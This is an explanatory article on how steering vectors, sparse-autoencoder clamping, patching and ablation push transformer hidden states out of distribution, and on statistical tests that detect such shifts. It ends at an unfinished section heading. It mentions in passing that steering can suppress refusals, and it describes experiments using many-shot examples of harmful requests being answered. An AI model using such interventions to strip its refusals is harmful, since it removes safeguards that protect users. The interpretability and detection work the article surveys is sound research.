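# Out-of-distribution hidden states in transformers and their effect on generated text

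## Hidden states and the interventions that change them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state or, in many papers, its "activation". Researchers can change a hidden state partway through the computation and let the remaining layers run on the changed version. Such a change, made while the model runs and without altering its weights, is called an inference-time intervention. Researchers use these interventions both to control what the model writes and to find out what its components do. Some interventions produce hidden states that ordinary text would almost never produce. These states are called "out of distribution", and the text that follows from them sometimes becomes repetitive or incoherent.

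### One token's path through the model

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers: stacks of layers in which each token can draw on the tokens before it and never on those after it. Take the token "friend" in "I went up to my friend and said". An embedding table turns it into a vector of fixed length, 1,600 numbers in the case of GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. That vector starts the residual stream, the running sum that carries the token's hidden state from layer to layer. In notation close to that of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the hidden state after layer l is

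hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where aˡ is the output of the layer's attention step and mˡ the output of its MLP.

Information passes from one token to another only through attention. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's hidden state. The dot products of this token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens give a set of weights, and aˡ is roughly the weighted mix of those tokens' values. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately, usually after the layer has added the attention output to the hidden state. Most models rescale the hidden state before both attention and the MLP.

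After the last layer, L, comes a final normalisation. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, it is RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

RMSNorm(h) = G·h / σ(h), with σ(h) = √( (1/d) Σ hᵢ² )

Here d is the number of coordinates. Because of the division, doubling every number in the final hidden state has no effect on the later steps. An unembedding matrix then turns the normalized state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program samples a token from those probabilities, or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

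The second run reuses the keys and values of the old tokens, which the program keeps in a cache. These stay the same when a new token arrives because no token depends on later ones. If someone alters a hidden state at layer 10, the layers above compute that token's keys and values from the altered state, and the attention of every later token uses them. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) writes steering in this recursive form. The model computes each new state from earlier states that already include the change, and then the intervention adds its vector again.

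### Adding a vector and clamping a feature

Steering is the simplest intervention to write down. It adds a fixed direction v, the steering vector, to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. The usual recipe for v takes two sets of texts, one that shows the wanted property and one that does not, and subtracts the means of their hidden states at the same layer and position:

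v = mean(h on texts with the property) − mean(h on texts without it)

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, showed that a single pair of contrasting texts can be enough to compute a steering vector. They ran GPT-2-XL on the words "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the hidden states, and added it to the model's hidden states as it continued "I hate you because". The completion became affectionate. The method is attractive because it needs no training and a user can raise or lower α at will. People have used steering to shift sentiment and topic, to suppress or strengthen refusals, and to give a model a persona.

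Mishra and colleagues define steering as adding a vector at every token. Turner and colleagues added theirs at only a few positions in the prompt, but the completion still changed because later tokens attend to those positions.

Feature clamping starts from a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on a model's recorded hidden states. As the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, describes it, the autoencoder rewrites a hidden state approximately as a sum of fixed "feature directions" dᵢ, each multiplied by a feature activation fᵢ:

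h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

with b a constant offset. A penalty during training keeps nearly all the fᵢ at zero for any one token, and many of the features that remain seem to match recognisable concepts. Clamping feature i means setting its activation to a constant c, high to amplify the concept and low to dampen it. If the rest of the hidden state stays as it was, this amounts to

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

which is steering with a strength that differs from token to token. A token whose feature already stands at c does not move at all, whereas plain addition would push it further. Some programs instead pass the autoencoder's whole reconstruction on to the next layer, and then the approximation error is a second change on top of the intended one. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies clamping to safety, holding refusal features high so that the model turns down more unsafe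 prompts. The best-known public case is Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration that Anthropic released in May 2024. As Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, recounts, the company used a sparse autoencoder to make its model Claude Sonnet answer as if it were the Golden Gate, or bring every subject round to it.

### Patching and ablation

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. With h(x) for the state on the original prompt and h(x*) for the state at the matching place on a second prompt,

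h′ = h(x*)

Suppose the first prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the second names the Colosseum. If patching one hidden state moves the answer from Paris to Rome, then that state carries information about which monument is in question. Researchers use the method to locate such information, and it is slow work: as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out, every component under test needs its own forward pass. The patch can be as large as a whole layer or as small as a neuron, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note. It can also cover only some directions of the hidden state. With P the projection onto those directions,

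h′ = (I − P)·h(x) + P·h(x*)

Both parts of this vector come from real text. Their combination may not.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls replacing a hidden state a "hard" intervention. A constant replaces the function that normally computes the state, so earlier layers no longer influence it. Steering adds a vector αv to the original state h, so earlier layers still influence the result unless αv is so large that it overwhelms h.

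Ablation tests how much a model relies on a component by replacing the component's output z with another value z̃, which shifts the residual stream by z̃ − z. The component is usually an attention step, an MLP or a smaller unit. McGrath and colleagues list four choices for z̃. Z(u) is the component's output on input u.

| Ablation | Formula | Source of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | z̃ = 0 | A vector of zeros |
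| Mean | z̃ = E[Z(u)] | The component's average output over many inputs |
| Noise | z̃ = Z(u + ε), ε ~ N(0, σ²) | Its output on the same input with random noise added |
| Resample | z̃ = Z(ũ), ũ ~ P(u) | Its output on another input from the same dataset |

If the score of the model's top token drops sharply after the replacement, the component mattered for that prompt. How far this result can be trusted depends on the choice of z̃. Zero is the easiest to implement, but McGrath and colleagues describe it as typically out of distribution unless the model was trained with dropout of whole layers or something similar. The mean can also be out of distribution, though less obviously, because an average of natural values need not be natural. For example, the average of the points on a ring lies in the hole. McGrath and colleagues consider resampling the most principled of the four options because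 each replacement is an actual output of the component on some text. Resampling is noisy, so they averaged the effects over 15 alternative prompts. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of how a model works, also uses resampling to keep its tests on-distribution. But resampling only ensures that the replaced part is natural. The rest of the residual stream still comes from the original prompt, and the sum of the two can be a vector that neither prompt would produce.

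### What training leaves open

During training, layer 20 of a model receives only the hidden states that layer 19 outputs on ordinary text. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts well from those states. Layer 20 produces an output for any vector, but training did not determine what that output should be for other kinds of vectors. Turner and colleagues were surprised that adding states from separate runs worked at all, since no one had trained the model to allow it. McGrath and colleagues make a similar point about ablation, which never occurs in their model's normal use.

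Grant and colleagues argue that patching and related methods assume the altered hidden states are realistic for the model, and that researchers often leave this assumption untested. They mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. For each of three common methods, they found that altered states differed more from natural ones than natural states differed from each other. They add that this does not by itself make the methods invalid. A network can respond sensibly to inputs that its training never covered, and steering at moderate strength is one example.

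Adding a steering vector to the hidden states at high strength often makes the generated text incoherent. Turner and colleagues built a vector from the pair "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" with "I'm sorry, I can't help you." With the vector added at layer 20 and a strength of 100, the continuation was about weddings but incoherent, and included "I don't know what i n the being of it. This is my wedding ." Turner and colleagues usually kept the strength below 15. They also obtained a readable completion from the same pair of texts: "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season."

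They chose the bad example to illustrate failure, so it doesn't show how often failure happens. They also sampled with a penalty on repeated tokens, which may have hidden some repetition. They reported only the generated text, not how far the hidden states had moved from natural ones. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists loss of text quality at high strength as a known limit of the method. The usual measure of this loss is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a model assigns to a text. Perplexity is low for predictable text and is only a rough guide to good writing.

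### How an altered state differs from an unusual prompt

A strange prompt, such as random characters or a page that mixes four languages, can also make a model write strangely, and it may produce rare hidden states. But the model still computes those states from real tokens with its usual weights. An intervention that adds αv to a hidden state h produces a vector that the layer below did not output for that text and might not output for any text.

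Mishra and colleagues prove a strong form of that last claim, showing that a steered hidden state almost surely matches no state that a prompt can produce. A model has a finite vocabulary and context window, so it accepts a finite number of prompts, and these can reach only a finite number of points in the continuous space of hidden states. Steering moves a state off one of these points, and a prompt could reproduce the new state only if that state were exactly another of them. The proof treats the distance between the steered state and any given prompt's state as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness, if the MLPs use a smooth activation function such as GELU. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn initial weights give an exact match with probability zero. Mishra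 and colleagues rely on earlier work to extend the result to trained models. It also holds for difference-of-means vectors. One could design a vector to force a match at a single token, but the two sequences of states would then almost surely differ at the next.

The theorems cover only exact equality, not distance. They would also hold for a steering vector a million times shorter than usual, which would presumably leave the text unchanged. They also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers. Mishra and colleagues studied distance only through experiments on three small models. In one, they searched the vocabulary for tokens whose natural hidden states would match the recorded ones, using prompts of the same length as the original. For unsteered states, the search recovered the original prompt. For steered states, it failed at the first token every time, and the nearest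 match was usually the original token, whose natural hidden state was still some distance from the steered one. They also tried longer prompts, which opened with up to 64 examples of harmful requests being answered. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the more examples they added, the further the natural hidden states were from the steered ones.

Prompting a model for a behaviour shifts its hidden states differently from steering it towards that behaviour with a vector. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had models write responses under an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, then recorded the hidden states on the same response with and without that instruction. The difference between the two recordings is the shift that the instruction causes. In Llama-3.2-3B, this shift was large at some tokens and near zero at others, and results were similar for other models and instructions.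 Ordinary steering adds the same αv at every steered token, including those that an instruction would barely change.

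## What it means for a hidden state to be out of distribution

Mishra and colleagues' theorem separates steered hidden states from natural ones even when the change is too small to affect the text. To connect an intervention with incoherent text, a researcher needs a definition that classes only some altered states as out of distribution. Researchers use several such definitions, and a vector can be out of distribution under one but not another.

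### Support, density, manifold and class

At any one layer, natural hidden states follow some probability distribution. The randomness comes from which text the model happens to be processing. The support of the distribution is, roughly, the set of all states that can occur. Grant and colleagues base their formal definition on it, for tasks with a fixed set of answers. They write S for the support of all natural states at the layer, and S_K for the support of those that come from inputs of class K, for example prompts whose correct answer is Rome. If a researcher alters a state to turn the answer into K, the altered state ĥ is "divergent", their word for out of distribution, when

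ĥ ∉ S_K

This is stricter than asking whether ĥ lies outside S. Suppose someone patches a state to change Paris into Rome, and the result equals a natural Paris state. It counts as divergent because it lies outside S_K, even though it lies in S and ordinary text produces exactly that vector. Calling it divergent makes sense when testing a claim about how the model represents Rome, but it doesn't help explain incoherent text, because from that state the model would presumably just write about Paris. The criterion also requires classes, which open-ended writing mostly lacks.

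Support also only classifies a state as inside or outside the distribution, without measuring how far outside it is. Taken strictly, the support is the finite set of points in Mishra and colleagues' proof, and almost any change to a state moves it outside that set. If a researcher models the states as a Gaussian instead, no vector lies outside the support, because a Gaussian has some density everywhere. Researchers therefore have to loosen the definition before using it, and there is more than one way to do that.

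A safe way to judge whether a hidden state is out of distribution is to compute some property of it, such as its distance from the mean, and check how rarely natural states have a value that extreme, whether high or low. Probability density is a less safe measure. It also allows for degrees, but in many dimensions it is a poor guide to what samples look like. For example, a standard Gaussian with 1,600 independent coordinates, the size of GPT-2-XL's hidden state, is densest at its mean, but nearly every sample lies about √1600 = 40 from that point. The standard deviation of this distance is only 0.7, so samples closer than 35 practically never occur, and none resemble the mean. Real hidden states are not standard Gaussians, but the same problem affects mean ablation, which replaces activations with their average.

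Another way is to suppose that natural states lie close to a thin surface, or manifold. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, state this as an assumption. For each layer there is a low-dimensional set M such that

Pr[ d(h(x), M) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

for any text x drawn from those the model handles stably. Here d is the distance to M, ε a radius and δ a small failure probability. They further assume that the remaining layers decode a state less reliably, or at least no more reliably, the further it is from M. They leave the shape of M open, which makes the assumption easy to accept and rather hard to refute.

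The distance to M also doesn't show where along M a state lands, and a surface can have stretches where no natural states occur. Steering moves a state along a straight line, which can leave a curved surface and meet it again. Xu and colleagues draw this case, with one crossing at a positive strength and one at a negative strength. So a given state's distance from M need not grow steadily with α, although they assume that reliability falls with strength on average.

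Grant and colleagues also use the convex hull of a class, which is the set of all weighted averages of its natural states. The hull can be too large because it fills gaps between natural states, such as the middle of a ring. A hull built from a finite sample can also be far too small. Suppose natural states vary independently in 400 directions, with standard deviation 1 in each. A new natural state then lies about 20 from the mean. If 2,000 recorded states are projected onto the line from the mean through the new state, their projections also have standard deviation 1, so the furthest is only about 3.5 from the mean. No weighted average of the recorded states can project further than that, so the new state is well outside the hull even though it is natural.

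A statistical definition is the most usable for questions about text quality, which concern whether later layers are working from vectors unlike those they were trained on. A hidden state is out of distribution if it has properties so extreme that they would be very improbable among natural hidden states from the same layer and the same kind of position. Low raw density alone is not enough.

### The reference sample

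Nobody observes the full distribution of natural states. Companies seldom publish the training text of their large models, and even with that text, a researcher could hardly store a hidden state for every token at every layer. Researchers can instead run the model on a few thousand texts, record the hidden states as a reference sample, and call an altered state "out of distribution" if it is unlike the states in that sample.

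Whether a state counts as out of distribution depends heavily on the reference corpus. Compared with states recorded on English Wikipedia, states that the model routinely produces on Python code may look very unusual. A broad mixture of texts avoids that error but makes the test more lenient, perhaps too lenient, since a state typical of Python would pass even if it appeared in the middle of a personal letter.

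Whether a hidden state is out of distribution also depends on its layer and position. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the usual norm and spread of hidden states change with depth, and a norm of 300 may be ordinary at one layer and far outside the usual range at another. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, while the thousandth can also attend to the 999 before it, so a sample that pools hidden states from both positions doesn't describe either very well.

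The reference distribution also determines what information some interventions remove. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the chosen texts, because the average keeps whatever is constant. One of their test tasks uses prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right continuation is Mary. If a researcher averages a component's output over prompts with the same sentence pattern but different names, the average loses the names but keeps the information that a name comes next, which an average over general web text would also lose.

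A sample of single hidden states also misses unusual combinations of states across positions. Patching a whole hidden state inserts a vector that real text produced, so no test on that vector alone could identify it as out of distribution. But the surrounding states come from a different text. If the state for "Colosseum" replaces one in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, later tokens can attend to information about both monuments at once. Detecting this mismatch would require recording which states occur together.

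### Natural parts, unnatural whole

The same thing can happen inside a single vector, where every coordinate has a familiar value and the combination never occurs. Grant and colleagues give a small example with four coordinates and an output

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

whose sign decides the model's answer. In natural states h₁ always equals h₂, so the first two terms cancel and only h₃ and h₄ count. One natural state is [1, 1, 1, 1], with y = 1. Another is [3, 3, −1, −1], with y = −1. Now copy the second coordinate of the second state into the first. The result is [1, 3, 1, 1]. A value of 3 is normal for the second coordinate and a value of 1 is normal for the first, but no natural state has both. The output becomes 1 − 3 + ½ + ½ = −1, so the answer flips.

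A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the second coordinate carries the answer, even though it has no influence when the states are natural. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, so the example proves only that the error is possible.

How far can a patch of this kind take a state from natural ones? A disc gives a clean answer. Let the natural states be all points (x, y) with x² + y² ≤ r². Take (0, r) as the state to alter and (r, 0) as the source. Both are natural, since they lie on the edge. Copying the source's first coordinate gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

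√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

This is also the worst case, because neither coordinate of a natural state can exceed r in size, so an exchange between two natural states can't produce a point further than r√2 from the origin. If both states are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, the patched point falls outside it about 9% of the time.

Grant and colleagues generalise the result. Call a set of states patch-closed if exchanging any coordinates between any two members always gives another member. They prove that a set M is patch-closed exactly when it is a full product,

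M = I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d

where Iᵢ contains the values that coordinate i takes among natural states. One direction is immediate: if every combination is allowed, patching cannot produce a forbidden one. For the other, choose any vector t whose coordinates each occur in some natural state. Begin with a natural state that has the right first coordinate. Patch in the second coordinate from a natural state that has the right value there, then the third, and so on. If M is patch-closed, each step stays in M, and the last step gives t. So M contains every combination of familiar values.

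If M is also convex, it must be a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, not a ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box. When the patch covers learned directions instead of the original coordinates, the box must line up with those directions. It would be surprising if a language model's hidden states formed such a box, because then the value of one coordinate would never limit the values another could take.

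The theorem shows only that some bad pair exists, not that bad pairs are common. How far a mixed state can lie from the center of the ball also depends on the number of source states. In a ball of radius r and any dimension, one exchange between two states cannot produce a state more than r√2 from the center, but taking each of 1,600 coordinates from a different state can produce one at a distance of r√1600, or 40r. That construction is extreme, but it suggests some caution about experiments that patch many components from many unrelated prompts at once.

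### What adding a vector does to length and angle

Steering does not recombine natural values. It pushes the state along a line, and the effect on length and angle follows from school geometry. For a unit vector v,

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h·v) + α²

Suppose h has norm 100 and is orthogonal to v, so the middle term is zero. The new norm is √(100² + α²), and the cosine between the new state and v is α divided by that norm.

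| Strength α | New norm | Cosine with v | Cosine with the original state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 112 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 141 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 316 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The norm grows slowly at first. At strength 50 it has increased by 12%, while the state has already turned by about 27 degrees. At 300 the state is mostly steering vector. If two tokens' original states each had norm 100 and were orthogonal to each other and to v, the steered states have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The vector difference between them is unchanged, but once the next layer has rescaled each state, the part that came from the text is about a third of its former size.

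If v is not orthogonal to h, adding it can change the state's direction without changing its norm. For example, if h has norm 100 and v is added with a strength of 100 at an angle of 120 degrees to h, the new norm is √(10,000 − 10,000 + 10,000) = 100, but the state has turned by 60 degrees. A check on the norm alone would miss this change.

Whether the state is out of distribution depends on how much natural states vary along v, which none of these figures measures. If their projections onto v have a standard deviation of 40, a push of 50 is a little over one standard deviation, which is not unusual. If the standard deviation is 5, the same push is ten standard deviations. The new norm is 112 in both cases. This is why the usual distance measures scale each direction by its natural variation.

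For a difference-of-means vector, a more natural unit of steering strength is the distance between the two means. Let μ_A and μ_B be the mean states on texts with and without the property, and let v = μ_A − μ_B, without rescaling v to length 1. Steering at α = 1 adds v to every B state, which moves their mean to μ_A. The B states keep their positions relative to one another, so some may still fall where no A state lies. At α = 5, their mean lies beyond μ_A by four times the distance between the original means. Strengths are therefore hard to compare across papers without knowing the length of v in each. Turner and colleagues' incoherent wedding example multiplied the difference between a single pair of texts by 100, a very large strength by this standard.

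### How far the four ablations leave natural states

Miller and colleagues argue that zero ablation and Gaussian noise in the token embeddings can take the model significantly out of distribution, while mean and resample ablation keep it closer to its usual states. This is more an argument about design than a measurement of hidden states, since their experiments measure outputs, such as how much of the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names remains after an ablation.

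Some arithmetic makes the grouping more precise, and also less tidy. Let a component's natural outputs have mean μ, and let s be their root-mean-square distance from μ. Zero ablation moves the output by √(‖μ‖² + s²) in the root-mean-square sense, mean ablation by s, and resampling from an unrelated text by s√2. With ‖μ‖ = 10 and s = 6:

| Replacement | Typical distance moved | Distance of the new output from the mean |
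|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about 6 |
| Zero | 11.7 | 10 |
| Mean | 6 | 0 |
| Resample | 8.5 | about 6 |

The effect of noise ablation depends on the variance of the noise. Very little noise hardly changes the output, but with a lot of noise, the component computes its output from embeddings that match no real token.

Mean ablation moves the output least, but it puts it at the centre of the natural outputs, where hardly any of them are found if they vary in many directions. Resampling moves the output further but puts it among natural outputs. McGrath and colleagues prefer resampling, so they are judging by where the output ends up rather than how far it moves. They mention in particular that resampling is more likely to preserve the extreme values that appear in a few coordinates of large models' activations.

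But a natural output can still fail to fit the rest of the residual stream, just as exchanging a coordinate can give a point outside the disc. An average output can also fail to fit, but it shifts the stream less. Which of the two leaves the whole stream more natural is not settled and may well depend on the component.

The size of the change also matters. If the stream has norm 100, even the zero ablation in the table shifts it by only about 12% of its norm, while steering at strength 100 shifts it by 100%. Ablating one small component is therefore often a much smaller change than strong steering, even when the replacement value is crude.

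### Measurements on three common methods

Grant and colleagues measured how far three interpretability methods move hidden states in practice. For each, they collected a set of altered states and a set of natural ones from the residual stream. They then estimated the earth mover's distance between the two sets, which is the smallest average distance one must move the points of one set to turn it into the other. Two finite samples of the same distribution never coincide, so this distance is above zero even with no intervention. To correct for that, they drew a second set of natural states, measured its distance from the first, and subtracted it:

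divergence = EMD(natural, altered) − EMD(natural, other natural)

The first method was mean-difference patching, which steers the model with a difference of means. They repeated an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt (2024) on how a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity in a text. They used 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and averaged the distances over all layers. The natural states for comparison came from texts that actually had the entities in the swapped arrangement. This baseline is demanding, and it is the right one because the patch tries to imitate those states.

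The second method used a sparse autoencoder at layer 25 of the same model, on 2,000 states. They encoded and decoded each state without clamping any features, then compared the result with natural states, so the divergence comes entirely from the autoencoder's approximation error.

The third was distributed alignment search, applied to 1,000 states from a Llama-based model on a price-tagging task. This method starts from a hypothesis that the model computes some variable, such as whether a price is above a bound. It learns a rotation of the hidden state that should isolate the variable in a few directions, then patches only those directions from one run into another. The training objective rewards rotations that produce the predicted answer, whether or not the patched state stays natural.

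The corrected distance was positive for all three methods. Grant and colleagues also ran the comparison with seven other measures, including the distance to the nearest natural state. They plotted the states along the two directions of greatest variance, where the natural and altered states visibly differ. These plots can mislead, because two directions out of several thousand can easily hide a shift or make a modest one look like complete separation. For mean-difference patching, the plots show layer 10, chosen because it had the lowest earth mover's distance. Grant and colleagues note that the distances did not always agree with how divergent the plots looked.

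Earth mover's distance is expressed in the units of the hidden state, so its raw size depends on the model and the layer. A positive excess shows that a shift exists, but judging whether the shift is large would require comparing it with the natural spread at that layer. These are measurements of hidden states, not of fluency. When Grant and colleagues discuss behaviour, they mean whether the model gave the predicted answer. Mean-difference patching can produce that answer with high accuracy while the patched states diverge from the natural distribution.

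In a toy experiment, they measured how little the answer reveals about whether a patched state resembles natural ones. They built artificial hidden states with two meaningful coordinates and ten classes, trained a small network to classify them, and then learned two alignments for patching one of the coordinates. They trained the first alignment on answers alone and the second to bring the patched state close to natural states with the same values.

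| Training of the alignment | Earth mover's distance | Patches that gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| On answers | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 99.7% |
| On closeness to natural states | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 99.9% |

The distances differ by a factor of more than four, while the success rates are nearly the same. These are small synthetic vectors, so the distances do not apply to language models. But if two patches can have such similar success rates at such different distances, success at the task is poor evidence that the states were natural.

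### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An altered hidden state affects the output only if it changes what later layers compute. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it does not affect the claim the researcher wants to make, and pernicious if it does.

The simplest harmless change is one that has no effect on later computation. In an example from Grant and colleagues' slides for a talk on the work, the next layer multiplies the state h by the matrix W with rows [1, −1] and [2, −2]. The vector v = [1, 1] gives Wv = [0, 0], so W(h + v) = Wh for every h. Adding a million times v would move the state far from any natural one without changing the layer's output. Similarly, a ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero, so making a negative input more negative doesn't change its output.

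The behavioural null-space extends this idea from one matrix to the whole remaining computation. If ψ maps hidden states to the model's output and X is a set of natural states, the behavioural null-space consists of the changes v for which

ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for all h in X

This condition is hard to meet in a transformer because every later layer takes its input from the residual stream. A direction that has no effect on layer 21 may well affect layer 30.

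A change can also be harmless when it lies along a direction that later layers use. Suppose the hidden state contains two quantities, a and b, where b is around 5 when a is high and around 1 when a is low, and later layers depend only on the sign of b. Patching b = 1 into a state with high a gives a pair that never occurs naturally. A distance measure would correctly flag the patched state, but the output stays the same because b is still positive.

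In pernicious divergence, the altered state typically activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural states. The model may then give the expected answer by a route it never uses on ordinary text. Whether this is a problem depends on what the researcher claims. Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found a pathway that does X and claiming to have found the pathway that does X. A hidden pathway is compatible with the first claim, since the circuit exists and produces the behaviour, but it undermines the second. Because harmlessness depends on the claim, they argue that no complete list of harmless divergences could be valid for every claim.

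Someone who steers a model to change its style makes no claim about mechanisms and can judge the intervention by the text alone. A hidden pathway is harmless for this purpose if the text reads well, and even a natural state is a failure if the text comes out wrong. An intervention judged "pernicious" in an interpretability experiment may therefore still produce readable text, and one judged "harmless" may produce bad prose, particularly if the experiment scored only a single answer token.

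The null-space is also hard to establish by testing. A change can leave the output unchanged in every context a researcher tries but alter it in another, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. If N(C) is the set of changes that have no effect in any context in C, and C₁ is the set of contexts actually tested, the dormant changes are those in N(C₁) but not in N(C). Ruling them out would require testing every context, which is infeasible, and Grant and colleagues conclude that any divergence outside the null-space is potentially pernicious. Generation makes the problem worse because each new token creates a new context. A change with no visible effect on the next token can still affect the fiftieth if the altered keys and values are in the cache by then.

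## Detecting out-of-distribution hidden states

To test whether an altered hidden state is out of distribution, a researcher needs a reference sample of natural states, a formula that turns a state into a score, and a cutoff. A sound cutoff is, say, the 95th percentile of scores from natural states that were not used to fit the formula. This flags 5% of natural states by design. Checking every layer of a 32-layer model at every token of a 200-token text takes 6,400 tests, so there would be about 320 false alarms even if no state had been altered.

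All the detectors below measure hidden states rather than text, and they can't establish whether later layers react to a shift. In a synthetic test in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, three distance measures flagged at least 93% of harmless shifts at cutoffs that caught 90% of the harmful ones.

### Norm, angle and projection

The cheapest check compares the norm of the altered state h′ with natural norms at the same layer:

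z = (‖h′‖ − m) / s

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the natural norms. Because norms grow with depth, each layer needs its own cutoff, and *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) gives this growth as one reason to measure angles instead. The paper's aim is to spot harmful prompts, whose states are natural, but the same score works on altered states:

θ = arccos( h′·r / (‖h′‖ ‖r‖) )

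where r is a reference direction, such as the mean natural state. The angle ignores length altogether, so a state at ten times its usual norm passes.

The norm and cosine similarity checks both work badly when a few coordinates have extreme values, as happens in large models. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 in every state and the others together have norm 100. The total norm is 1,005, and doubling every other coordinate raises it by only 1.5%, to 1,020. Two states whose other coordinates are at right angles still have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The norm check is also useless if the steering method preserves the norm, as a guard in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does.

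For someone who knows the steering vector, the projection onto it is more informative, because at the steered layer the whole change lies along v. With v scaled to length 1,

z = (v·h′ − m) / s

where m and s now come from natural projections. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks a z-score of this kind at each steering strength, together with the L2 norm of the change. For a method it abbreviates as SwFC, both rose with strength. For two others, StTP and StMP, the z-score rose only slightly. It stayed at roughly a third of SwFC's level when steering for honesty, and orders of magnitude lower for compassion. The L2 norm needs no reference sample, but for a plain added vector it is just the strength times the length of v, so it cannot show whether a shift is unusual.

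A projection can also stay in its natural range while the combination of values does not. Let two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Raising one of them by 1 looks like a shift of one standard deviation. But once the other coordinate is fixed, natural states vary by only 0.14, so the shift is really about seven standard deviations. *Steering Awareness* (2025) analyses a test that can take this into account. It treats steering as a shift in the mean of a Gaussian whose covariance Σ stays the same. Under that model, the best score for a known vector is

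s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ)

The paper acknowledges that the Gaussian model is inexact. The score also tests for one particular push, not for unnaturalness in general, so natural text that strongly expresses the concept can also score high.

### Mahalanobis distance

Patching and ablation have no steering vector to project onto, and a researcher may want one test for all interventions. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state lies from the mean μ of the reference sample, scaling every direction by its natural variation:

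D(h′) = √( (h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ) )

Take natural states that vary in only two uncorrelated directions, with a standard deviation of 10 along x and 0.5 along y. The formula becomes

D = √( (x/10)² + (y/0.5)² )

with x and y measured from the mean. A state that starts at the mean and moves 5 units along x has D = 0.5, which is entirely ordinary. Moving 5 units along y gives D = 10, and a Gaussian would practically never produce that. The Euclidean distance is 5 in both cases.

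A model is called elliptical if density depends only on D, because points with the same D form an ellipse. *Genesis Steering* (2026) assumes an elliptical model for the hidden states of its training data. Such a model fits a single compact cloud well but a curved surface badly. For example, if the states lie on a ring of radius 10, the standard deviation in each direction is about 7.1, so every state on the ring has D ≈ 1.4, while the empty centre has D = 0.

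Something similar may happen with steering. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering in a straight line with steering along a manifold fitted to the natural states, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Straight-line steering produced output probabilities further from the model's natural ones. A straight path between opposite points on a ring passes through the hole, and the Mahalanobis distance falls as it nears the center.

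### The same distance in 4,096 dimensions

The 8-billion-parameter Llama models have hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. For simplicity, we can assume that natural states are Gaussian and rescale them so that every direction has a standard deviation of 1. D² is then the sum of 4,096 squared values, each averaging 1. It has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90, so D is typically about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

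Now add 10 units in one direction. Looked at alone, that direction shows a shift of ten standard deviations. The average of D² rises by 10² = 100, and

√(4,096 + 100) ≈ 64.8

The distance has gone up by 0.8, barely more than its natural spread. The 95th percentile for natural states is about 65.2, so a test at that cutoff catches only about 30% of the shifted states. A test on the projection onto the shifted direction would catch nearly all of them. The full distance does poorly because it adds up the ordinary variation in 4,095 directions that the intervention did not change.

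Natural states also differ in overall scale, which makes the shift even harder to detect. If the scale varies by 5% from token to token, the spread of D is above 3, and the same shift moves D by only a quarter of that spread.

The mean has D = 0, the best possible score, even though no natural state resembles it in so many dimensions. A one-sided test, which flags only large distances, will always pass the mean and will favour any method that pulls states toward it. A two-sided test, which also flags distances below a lower cutoff, removes the problem with no extra computation.

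### Reducing the dimension first

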